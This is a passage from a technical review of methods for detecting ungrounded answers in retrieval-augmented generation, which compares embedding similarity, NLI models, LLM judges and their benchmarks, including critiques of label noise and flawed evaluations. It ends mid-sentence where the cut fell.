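TRIVIA+ also has an unusual mix of errors. Based on the detection rates that Chen and colleagues report for each type of error, its test set appears to contain 197 answers that contradict the context and only 27 whose worst fault is an addition. In RAGTruth, additions are much more common than contradictions, and *MiniCheck* describes contradictions as rare in LLM-AggreFact. One likely reason for the difference is that the search for answers unlike the reference answer would tend to find answers that are simply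 wrong. A detector that is good at catching contradictions but poor at catching additions would therefore look better on TRIVIA+ than on RAGTruth.

### Natural and prompted errors

Chen and colleagues compared six detectors on HaluEval, the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and TRIVIA+. The fine-tuned classifier is a Mistral-7B model trained separately on each dataset, and the judges all use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sampling detectors look for disagreement among repeated answers. The first row gives the F1 of a detector that flags every answer.

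| Detector (F1) | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.670 |
| Sampling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| Sampling, GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.614 |

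The fine-tuned classifier is nearly perfect on prompted errors but scores only about two thirds on natural ones. Its F1 scores on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are similar, but it beats flagging everything by 36 points on RAGTruth and by only 14 on TRIVIA+.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of ungrounded answers, so it allows a fairer comparison across the three datasets. Calculated from the published scores, the classifier's balanced accuracy falls from 0.996 on HaluEval to 0.81 on RAGTruth and 0.74 on TRIVIA+. The plain judge scores 0.815, 0.825 and 0.766 on the same datasets, in that order. Because the judge did no worse on RAGTruth's natural errors than on HaluEval's prompted ones, it is hard to attribute the classifier's drop to HaluEval being an easier test of support.

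A more plausible explanation is that the classifier learned to recognise where an answer came from. HaluEval's wrong answers come from ChatGPT and its correct ones from an existing dataset, so a classifier can use style to tell them apart without checking the context. Chen and colleagues also plotted vector representations of the answers. HaluEval's prompted errors were separate from its correct answers, whereas the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the grounded answers. A high score on prompted errors is therefore weak evidence that a trained detector will work on real traffic, particularly if its training and test data were produced the same way.

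Training a model on prompted errors can still be useful if someone tests it on natural ones. The best classifier in *MiniCheck* was trained on 14,000 examples that GPT-4 helped construct and 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset. Training it without the GPT-4 examples lowered its average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 74.7% to 59.9%.

### Long contexts

Every detector had a lower F1 on contexts of over 5,000 characters than on contexts of under 1,000. The fine-tuned classifier's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504, and the plain judge's fell from 0.712 to 0.621. Chen and colleagues conclude that all detectors degrade sharply on long contexts.

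That conclusion doesn't seem to hold for the plain judge. In TRIVIA+, 40% of the answers with short contexts are ungrounded, compared with 28% of those with long contexts, and a lower share reduces F1 even if the detector works equally well. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.57 on the short contexts and 0.44 on the long ones. If the judge flagged ungrounded answers and passed grounded ones at its overall rates in both groups, its F1 would still fall from about 0.73 to 0.64, which matches the observed drop of 0.09.

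The same calculation for the fine-tuned classifier also predicts a drop of about 0.09, but the actual drop was 0.22, so long contexts do seem to hurt its performance. Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of the examples out of its training data, which may be part of the reason. The sampling detector built on Claude fell by 0.23, also far more than the change in shares explains. But the long-context part of the test set has only roughly 200 answers, about 55 of them ungrounded, so differences of a few points mean little.

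Length can also stop a detector from running. Chen and colleagues tried ReDeEP, which looks for signs of ungrounded text in the internal states of a Llama 2 model. It ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers, depending on model size, and its F1 of about 0.53 was barely above the score from flagging everything.

### Labels written by a language model

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have a language model write them. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects detectors' scores. They had a model label the TRIVIA+ answers using the same prompt as their plain judge, then scored the other detectors against these labels instead of the human ones. The model's labels were right for only 74.9% of the answers.

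The judge with three examples got an F1 of 0.692 against the clean human labels and 0.929 against the model's labels, although its verdicts were the same in both cases. The fine-tuned classifier's F1 rose only from 0.663 to 0.708, so the judge's lead grew from 3 points to 22.

Using one model's labels to score a similar model is circular. Suppose the labelling model marks "Claims must be filed online" as grounded because it considers the sentence a reasonable inference from the warranty. A second judge that makes the same mistake will pass the sentence and get credit for it. A better detector will correctly flag the sentence, and the benchmark will count that as a false alarm. The score then measures agreement with the labelling model, which is a good stand-in for accuracy only if that model is rarely wrong or if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Here the judge differed from the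 labelling model mainly by three examples in its prompt, so the 0.929 mostly reflects how few verdicts those examples changed.

Other kinds of label noise had different effects. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of making 15% of the labels wrong. When they used the labels of annotators who had disagreed with the majority, the judge with examples scored 0.682, almost the same as with clean labels. When they flipped labels at random, it scored 0.613. They suggest that annotators mostly mislabel borderline answers, where detectors err in both directions anyway, while random flips also mislabel easy ones. The size and direction of the error in a score therefore depend on both the rate of label errors and whether the labels and the detector tend to be wrong about the same answers.

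Wrong labels in the training data did less damage in this experiment. The fine-tuned classifier's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of noise. F1 barely changed for the judge that was given only three examples from the noisy data.

Published benchmarks have the same circularity. *RAGBench* (2024) used GPT-4-turbo to write its labels. The procedure prompts GPT-4-turbo for a verdict on the whole answer and on each sentence, and repeats the labelling up to three times if these conflict. Fewer than 2% of the cases still conflicted after that. The check catches occasional mistakes, but not those that GPT-4-turbo makes consistently.

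*LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with answers from Mistral-Nemo-12B and two small Qwen2.5 models, and uses the larger Qwen2.5-32B to label them. In a sample check, most of the spans Qwen2.5-32B flagged were real errors, and its mistakes were mainly false alarms. A detector that correctly leaves the wrongly flagged spans unflagged will appear to have missed errors, and a judge built on Qwen2.5-32B might score too high.

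### Mistakes and ambiguity in human labels

Human labels also contain many mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label error rates between 6% and 21% in existing datasets, and concluded that many apparent mistakes by language models were mistakes by annotators.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a refined version and finds 1,546 answers on which they differ. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of these. In one example, the source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model writes "100 passengers and 5 crew". This is a clear error that an annotator could easily miss. But 39% of the newly marked spans, the largest group, are unsupported generalisations, and another 18% are inferences stated as fact. Many of these could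 have been marked because of a stricter rule about inference rather than closer reading.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such problems change the ranking of detectors. The researchers used a language model to discard statements that can't be verified on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They then drew 1,749 claims from fourteen datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and had four language models check each one. If a model's verdict differed from the human label and its reasoning passed three automatic quality checks, two of the researchers examined the case.

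Seo and colleagues examined 344 claims this way. They judged the original label wrong in 117 cases, the model wrong in 68, and the remaining 159 ambiguous. Judging one of the ambiguous claims requires knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, which the article doesn't explain. Others involve rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 supports "1,000". They corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous claims, and scored the detectors again with macro F1.

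| Detector (macro F1, %) | Original labels | After correction and removal | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 11.1 |

MiniCheck-7B, the only fine-tuned classifier in the comparison, dropped from second place to fifth. The change affected about 16% of the claims, and the detectors that swapped places had initially scored within four points of one another.

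It is less clear that the new ranking is right. Scores of around 10 on the ambiguous claims are far worse than guessing, and the selection procedure largely explains them. A claim could enter that group only if a language model's verdict had differed from its label, so other language models' verdicts would tend to differ from the label too. Removing these claims was bound to help the language models more than MiniCheck, which had no part in the selection. The corrections had the same bias, since a label could change only if a language model's verdict had differed from it. Seo and colleagues left the four models used for selection out of the ranking to avoid favouring them, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of the four and may well share some of their tendencies.

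The study gives good reason to distrust differences of a few points on these benchmarks, but weaker reason to believe that language models are better than fine-tuned classifiers. Seo and colleagues filtered and rebalanced the claims first, so they caution that their 16% figure doesn't apply to the original datasets.

### Do the model's reasons sway the people who check them?

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) went further in letting models challenge human labels. It had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and, if it thought the summary ungrounded, quoted the unsupported words. Two of the researchers then judged the cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and 100 of the roughly 240 in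 SummEval.

After adjudication, Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's rose from 86.0% to 90.2%. When both models' answers differed from the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval cases.

The adjudicators saw the models' reasons before deciding, and may have been persuaded by wrong ones. They also had no shared definition of a hallucination, so each used their own. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the case, and each of the two models had a vote.

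The adjudicators accepted "ungrounded" verdicts more often than "grounded" ones, which is some evidence that they did not simply defer to the models, since both kinds of verdict came with reasons. According to counts calculated from the published percentages, when both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators upheld 43 of 44 "ungrounded" verdicts but only 27 of 40 "grounded" ones. When only one model disagreed with the label, they upheld its verdict in 29 of 34 cases where it was "ungrounded" and 1 of 23 where it was "grounded".

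The adjudicators therefore seem to have followed the marked words more than the models themselves. They judged the summary ungrounded in 94 of the 101 cases where at least one model had marked words, but in only 13 of the 40 where the original label alone called it ungrounded and no words were marked. This may be entirely proper, because an error is much easier to confirm once someone has pointed to it. It may also be that almost any phrase looks doubtful when singled out, especially to a reader without a fixed definition. The data fit either explanation, or a mix of both.

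Seo and colleagues' results are also evidence against simply deferring to reasoning that passes automatic checks. Their annotators read reasoning that had passed three such checks, but rejected it in 68 of 344 cases and found something debatable in another 159.

I think the choice of which cases to review is a bigger problem than persuasion.

Neither study rechecked the original labels that the models agreed with. If the annotators and the models all missed the same error, it stayed in the data and counted as a correct verdict for the models. When both models disagreed with a label, reviewing it could only raise their scores or leave them unchanged.

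A better design would include a control group. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of more subjective labelling tasks, had five annotators label each of 200 quotes without help, and compared their labels with those of annotators who saw a language model's suggestions. For groundedness, one group of adjudicators could see only the context and the answer, while another also saw the marked words and the reasons. Both groups would need to review a random sample of the cases where the models agree with the original label, because only those cases can contain errors that the models and the label share.

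## Why does embedding similarity miss so many ungrounded answers?

Embedding similarity measures how alike an answer and its context are, and an ungrounded answer can be very much like its context.

### From text to a suspicion score

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector for each token, taking the neighbouring tokens into account, then combines these into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging. The vector from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model common in this research, has 384 numbers whether the text is a sentence or a paragraph.

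Developers train an embedding model on pairs of related texts, more than a billion of them for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Training typically moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) argues that this rewards shared topic, vocabulary and sentence structure, but not truth. "Sydney" and "Canberra" should therefore be about equally close to a question about Australia's capital.

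The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

A detector usually compares the answer with each passage in the context and keeps the highest cosine, since one supporting passage may be enough. The suspicion score is one minus that value:

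suspicion = 1 − max over passages d of cos(answer, d).

Comparing the answer and context sentence by sentence gives a finer score. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a version that finds the most similar context sentence for each answer sentence, then averages the similarity scores.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to compare a machine translation or image caption with a reference text. It keeps one vector per token and matches each token to the most similar token in the other text. Precision is the average similarity over the tokens of the text under review, recall is the average over the tokens of the reference, and F1 combines the two. If the context replaces the reference, precision is the most useful of the three, because recall falls whenever a short answer leaves out parts of a long context.

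Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so a value such as 0.85 means little by itself. Zhang and colleagues rescale the scores using the average for random pairs of sentences. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their order, so it can't make a detector better at ranking answers.

### Why a changed number barely moves the vector

The warranty in the earlier example covers parts for two years and labour for one. The false sentence "The warranty covers parts and labour for two years" has nine words, and all of them except "and" also appear in the context. Nearly every token therefore has a close match, and the sentence vector should be close to the context's too. The error is in how the words combine, because "two years" now applies to labour as well as parts.

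A correct answer may resemble the context much less than a false one does. "Replacement components are free for 24 months, repair work for only 12" shares only the word "for" with the context. In an invented example, the cosine with the context is 0.94 for the false sentence, 0.78 for the correct paraphrase and 0.10 for a sentence about cookery. The suspicion scores (1 minus the cosine) are 0.06, 0.22 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.5 flags the cookery sentence but misses the false one, and any threshold low enough to flag the false sentence also flags the correct paraphrase.

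Embedding similarity can stay high even when an edit reverses a text's meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a check in agent software that was meant to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, yet the two instructions had a cosine of 0.96. The check flagged only cosines below 0.60 and caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. Its scores were least informative for edits that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should".

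Frias attributes this to how people edit. Reversing an instruction requires changing only a word or two, so the reversed version shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, compared with about 6% for a faithful rewrite in different words.

Embedding models are particularly weak at comparing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers, one stating a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models scored 56%, and smaller models scored 51%. One reason may be that the vectors reflect how a number is written more than how large it is, which *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found for 19 of 24 models.

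The evidence on negation is more mixed. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. But in tests from *Sentence Smith* (2025), negating a sentence caused embedding models to err in only 29% of cases.

Some vectors do contain information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, though the test sets had only ten pairs of each kind. The software check still performed no better than chance when it used the best of the audited models, because it has to handle edits whose wording varies freely, and wording affects the cosine more than meaning does.

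### *The Semantic Illusion*

Sinha (2025) makes the most direct case against similarity detectors in *The Semantic Illusion*, which tests three scores and their average. The embedding score is the suspicion formula above, with passages and answers encoded by the BGE-base model. The entailment score uses an NLI model to measure how strongly the documents support each sentence of the answer, then takes one minus the support for the least-supported sentence. The token score is the share of the answer's content words that have no reasonably similar word in the documents.

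Sinha set the thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that guarantees a chosen catch rate. It needs a calibration set of answers already known to be ungrounded. With 599 such answers and a target of 95%, the steps are:

1. Score all 599 answers and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Take the 30th lowest score as the threshold, because 5% of 600 is 30.
3. Flag any new answer that scores at least this much.

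If a new ungrounded answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 600 positions in the ranking. It falls below the threshold in 30 of them, so the detector misses it 5% of the time. (Sinha rounds up where the guarantee requires rounding down, but with several hundred calibration answers this costs only about a tenth of a percentage point.)

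The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. Under this rule, even random scores would catch 95% of ungrounded answers, but they would also flag 95% of grounded ones. The baseline for the false alarm rates in the next table is therefore 95%, not zero. All results are for the average of the three scores.

| Test set | Source of the errors | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
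|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% | 0.98 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write wrong answers | 94.5% | 100% | 0.47 |
| RAGTruth | Natural errors by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 0.53 |
| WikiBio | Natural errors by GPT-3 in biographies | 96.5% | 50% | 0.73 |

Sinha concludes that real hallucinations keep the topic and style of a faithful answer, so embedding similarity can't detect them. The swapped answers were easy to catch because they had little to do with the document.

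The RAGTruth result supports this conclusion best, since the errors are natural and people labelled them. But it rests on only 65 grounded answers, so the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 95%. Even 77% would be only a modest improvement on random scores. Sinha also finds rates between 85% and 90% for every task and model family, and infers that the failure doesn't depend on the model. But each of those groups has only about twenty grounded answers, too few to rule out sizeable differences. The whole WikiBio dataset has at most about 19.

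### What went wrong on HaluEval

ChatGPT was prompted to produce HaluEval's errors, though Sinha calls them real. *HaluEval* gives the instruction, which was to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". Sinha read 30 of the errors and judged 87% subtle, which is what ChatGPT was told to produce.

This undermines one of Sinha's broader claims, that training models on human feedback makes their errors more plausible and so harder for embeddings to detect. The evidence is that ChatGPT's errors in HaluEval were harder to catch than GPT-3's in WikiBio. But only ChatGPT was prompted to deceive, and the two datasets also differ in task and length.

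On HaluEval, the detector does worse than random at every catch rate Sinha tried. For example, catching 81% of the ungrounded answers meant flagging 90% of the grounded ones. Yet the average suspicion score is slightly higher for ungrounded answers (0.332) than for grounded ones (0.302). Both can be true if some ungrounded answers resemble the document more closely than almost any grounded answer does. Length may be one reason, because the instruction allowed an ungrounded answer to be about five words longer than the grounded one, which might be as short as "Conservative". That left more room to repeat the document's wording.

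In the published averages, ungrounded text scores higher than grounded text on both HaluEval and WikiBio. The gap is much wider on WikiBio, where the averages are 0.162 for ungrounded text and 0.066 for grounded text. These results contradict Sinha's additional claim that the direction reverses between the datasets, with ungrounded answers scoring higher on WikiBio and lower on HaluEval.

Other embedding scores do well on HaluEval. Marín divided the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and context. A low ratio suggests the answer is close to the question and doesn't draw on the context. The ratio's AUROC on 10,000 HaluEval questions averaged 0.805 across five embedding models. The cosine between answer and question, which doesn't use the context, reached 0.941.

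That second result comes from a score computed without the context, so it can't measure support. The score probably relies on the differences in style described earlier, as Marín also suspects. Marín then had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and compared these wrong answers with correct ones of similar length. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. These pairs test truth rather than support by a document, but they suggest that HaluEval can make embeddings look much better than they are, as well as much worse.

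### The judge and the entailment models

Sinha ran several other detectors on HaluEval, including GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge received the document and the answer and returned one word.

| Detector on HaluEval | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base embeddings | 94.3% | 100% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% | 0.47 |
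| Two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 67% | 7% | 0.80 |
| Sinha's averaged score, lower catch rate | 67% | about 78% | about 0.45 |

Comparing the judge's 7% false alarm rate with the embeddings' 100% is unfair because the judge missed a third of the ungrounded answers, while the embeddings missed about 5%. Sinha addresses this by estimating that the averaged score would still flag about 78% of grounded answers if it caught only as many ungrounded ones as the judge did, so the judge is far better on this data. But a user who needs to catch 95% of ungrounded answers can't do so with this judge, because it gives a one-word verdict rather than a score with an adjustable threshold.

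A pair of NLI models did better than embedding similarity, which doesn't fit the claim that all "semantic" methods fail. The pair flagged 57% of grounded answers, with an uncertainty range from 46% to 68%. That is too many for most uses, but well below the 93% that random scores would give at the same catch rate. A single NLI model did as badly as the embeddings, flagging every grounded answer. Entailment and similarity measure different things, so the failure of one is weak evidence about the other.

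These results also don't establish a general limit on embeddings, despite the subtitle's "Certified Limits". Conformal prediction certifies the catch rate of a particular score on a particular kind of data, but it sets no minimum false-alarm rate for untested encoders. Marín gives a theoretical reason to expect failure when true and false answers share their wording, but says that a proof for all encoders of this type is still an open problem.

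### Similarity features on RAGTruth and on knowledge graphs

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a larger test on natural errors, using RAGTruth's 5,767 answers to questions. The method links an answer sentence to a passage if their cosine similarity is at least 0.4, and links passages to each other and to the question in the same way. A simple classifier then combines five features of this graph. The best single feature was the share of answer sentences with at least one linked passage. Its AUROC on the test answers was 0.589, compared with 0.556 for all five features together and 0.5 for chance.

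Two of the answers show why. Llama-2-13B mentioned a SIM card in reply to a question about an on-screen warning, and none of the answer's sentences linked to any passage. GPT-4 explained how to clean under a laptop keyboard and added a step that isn't in the passages, but worded it so similarly to them that the answer got the highest possible score. The method also ignores sentences of ten tokens or fewer, counting punctuation, so it would skip both sentences of the warranty answer.

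The study's main finding is that the signal depends on which model wrote the answer. Grounded answers had better-connected graphs than ungrounded ones for the three Llama 2 models, but the reverse was true for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B. The study's explanation is that stronger models stay close to the wording of their passages even when they add something. That is plausible, but the reversal depends heavily on the 0.4 threshold. At 0.6 and 0.7, grounded answers scored higher for all six models. The test set also contains only about 6 ungrounded answers from GPT-4 and 11 from GPT-3.5, if their error rates there match those in the full dataset.

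Reversing the score for GPT and Mistral answers raised the overall AUROC to 0.669. The study presents this as evidence of a hidden signal, but the AUROC within the two groups of models is only 0.524 and 0.509, so the improvement must come from the groups' different error rates, which inflate the overall AUROC as explained earlier. Flagging every Llama answer and no others would give about 0.64.

Similarity also contributes little in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, where the context is a list of facts from a film database. The similarity feature compares the answering model's internal vectors for the answer and the facts. For Llama-2-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.63 alone. Adding a measure of the model's attention raised the AUROC to 0.66, and adding surface cues such as answer length and comma counts raised it to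 0.83.

Even the 0.63 may be too high, because the study starts from the correct answer when choosing which facts to compare, and a working system doesn't have that answer. The labels also record whether the answer matched the correct one, not whether the facts supported it. The study includes BERTScore as a baseline, with an AUROC of 0.64 for Llama-2-7B and 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B, but according to its appendix this compared the answer with the question, so it doesn't test BERTScore against a context.

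### Where similarity does help

A low similarity is more informative than a high one. In Sinha's test, swapped-in answers had an average suspicion score of 0.49, against 0.11 for correct answers, and the two groups' scores didn't overlap. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) reports that similarity can also reveal translations that are unrelated to their source. A RAG system could use similarity as a first check that takes little compute, to catch answers to the wrong question or from the wrong document, but passing the check would mean only that the answer is on topic.

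Similarity is also useful for finding evidence to give a better detector. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking* (2026) describes how RAG systems already search this way, converting the question into a vector and fetching the passages whose vectors are most similar. A detector can do the same with each claim in an answer, then pass the best matches to an NLI model or a judge. This keeps the input short when the context is many pages long.

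Fetching several matches is safer than fetching one. If an answer claims that the warranty covers labour for two years, the most similar sentence in the context may well be "The warranty covers parts for two years", which shares most of the claim's words. The sentence that refutes the claim, "Labour is covered for one year", could easily rank second. A detector given only the top match would then have to label the claim unmentioned rather than contradicted.

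## What can natural language inference models catch?

An NLI model processes the context and the answer together, whereas an embedding model turns each into a vector separately and never compares their words directly. The NLI model can relate "labour" in the answer to "labour" in the context, so it may detect that the two periods differ.

### Premise, hypothesis and three probabilities

In NLI, the premise is the text assumed to be true, and the hypothesis is the text being tested against it. A groundedness detector uses the context as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. The order matters because "The warranty covers parts for two years" entails "The warranty covers parts", but the second sentence does not entail the first. The model's three probabilities add up to 1. For the warranty answer, a good model might return these values.

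| Claim | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty covers parts for two years. | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The warranty covers labour for two years. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Claims must be filed online. | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

The third claim is an addition, which is also ungrounded, so a detector has to flag neutral verdicts as well as contradictions. The usual suspicion score, one minus the entailment probability, is high for both and gives the three claims 0.05, 0.95 and 0.90. The benchmark *TRUE* (2022) likewise treats everything except entailment as inconsistent when it converts three-way labels to two.

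### Splitting both texts

NLI models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences, while a context may run to many pages. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attribute early failures to this mismatch, including a test in which NLI models judged news summaries with only 52% accuracy. In their example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in the four-sentence document, but an NLI model given both texts in full assigned entailment a probability of 0.91.

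SummaC splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

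The method keeps the highest probability in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough, and averages these three values to get 0.67. Without the last summary sentence, the average would be 0.985. Readers can also see from the table which summary sentence lacks support.

Taking the highest value makes false matches more likely in longer documents, since every extra sentence is another chance for one. If an NLI model wrongly found entailment in 1% of unrelated pairs, and its errors were independent, an unsupported claim would have a 39% chance of at least one false match among 50 sentences (1 − 0.99^50). A second version of SummaC therefore uses the whole column, counting how many document sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges. A small trained layer then turns those counts into one score.

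On six datasets of news summaries, the simple version averaged 72.1% balanced accuracy and the trained version 74.4%. An NLI model applied to whole documents averaged 61.3%. The best earlier method, which generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary and the source, averaged 69.4%.

Laban and colleagues conclude that NLI models need sentence-level input to work well, but their follow-up tests suggest that the training data matter just as much. They ran the simple version with two NLI models, one trained on the general dataset MNLI and the other on MNLI plus VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits that change whether a claim is supported.

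| Splitting (balanced accuracy, %) | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Summary into sentences | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Both into sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Summary into sentences, document into pairs of sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |

Splitting both texts added 14 points for the first model and nothing for the second. The whole-document baseline of 61.3% used a model trained only on MNLI, while SummaC's headline results used the better-trained model, so much of the gap probably comes from the training data. Splitting is still necessary when the context exceeds the model's input limit, which is 512 tokens for many NLI models.

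### Support spread over several passages

Suppose the answer says "Parts are covered for a year longer than labour." The context's two sentences together support this claim, but neither entails it alone, so a good NLI model should return "neutral" for each. The highest entailment probability therefore stays low, and the detector wrongly flags the claim as ungrounded.

Larger pieces of the document help if the relevant sentences are next to each other. With SummaC's trained version, blocks of two document sentences scored 74.7%, against 74.4% for single sentences. If the period for parts is on page 2 and the period for labour is on page 9, any block that contains both also contains the six pages between them.

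HallDetect, a detector from Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tries several sizes at once. It cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes 31 in total, and compares each claim with all of them. A language model extracts the claims first. Each claim's score is

score = highest entailment probability in any piece − highest contradiction probability in any piece.

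The suspicion score for the answer is one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the answer outright.

Oukelmoun and colleagues compared this method with embedding similarity, repeated sampling and LLM judges on four benchmarks, and it did best on three. The judges were compressed models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, chosen to run on a home graphics card, so the result doesn't extend to strong judges. Because the method uses at most 31 pieces per document, longer documents have longer pieces. In a 32-page contract, the smallest piece is two pages long.

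HallDetect's formula detects additions less reliably than contradictions. With the probabilities from the warranty table, the sentence about online filing would score 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. In an answer with seventeen other claims that each score 0.94, the suspicion score would be 0.19, and the answer would pass at the threshold of 0.5 that Oukelmoun and colleagues use. If the contradiction probability were 0.11 instead of 0.03, the claim's score would be negative and HallDetect would flag the answer. When the context doesn't mention a claim, the entailment and contradiction probabilities are both small, and the verdict on a long answer can depend on which is larger.

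### TRUE, AlignScore and their successors

*TRUE* tested twelve automatic methods on eleven human-labelled datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters, which read each text whole, had an average AUROC of 0.815, and SummaC's simple version had 0.814. Both did much better than BERTScore, the token-similarity method from the previous section, which had 0.714. These averages leave out two datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data.

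So a large enough NLI model could match SummaC without splitting the text, though a smaller model of the same type reached only 0.768. The best methods all got worse on contexts of more than 200 tokens, but the large model's AUROC was still above 0.825 on the longest group, over 500 tokens. Even those contexts are short for a RAG system.

*With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) beat the earlier methods on the same benchmark, also without scoring every pair of sentences. It adapted the NLI training data to dialogue, used the contradiction probability as well as the entailment probability, and ran the model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off.

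AlignScore, another 2023 method, broadened the training data instead. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), it was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase. It splits the context into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each answer sentence against every chunk, and averages the highest score for each sentence. SummaC uses the same procedure with smaller chunks and a different model.

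AlignScore's largest gain over the SummaC model was on SummEdits, ten datasets in which GPT-3.5 had inserted errors into correct summaries. Its average AUROC there was 0.806, compared with 0.596 for the SummaC model. On five of the older SummaC datasets, AlignScore scored 0.829 and the SummaC model 0.805.

Wang and colleagues then beat AlignScore with about a tenth of its training data, after removing noisy examples and adding examples with altered names and numbers. Their model's average AUROC over three benchmarks was 0.864, compared with 0.832 for AlignScore. They started from a stronger base model, a public NLI version of the DeBERTa encoder, which nearly matched AlignScore before this extra training, with a score of 0.821.

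General NLI models have also performed worse than trained fact-checkers and LLM judges. Bouke compared a general NLI model with AlignScore, MiniCheck and an LLM judge on RAGTruth sentences. The judge and a fact-checker given the full context were more accurate than the NLI model.

### Retrieving the evidence first

*Grounded in Context*, by Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025) at the software vendor Deepchecks, avoids comparing every claim with every part of the context. The method works in six steps:

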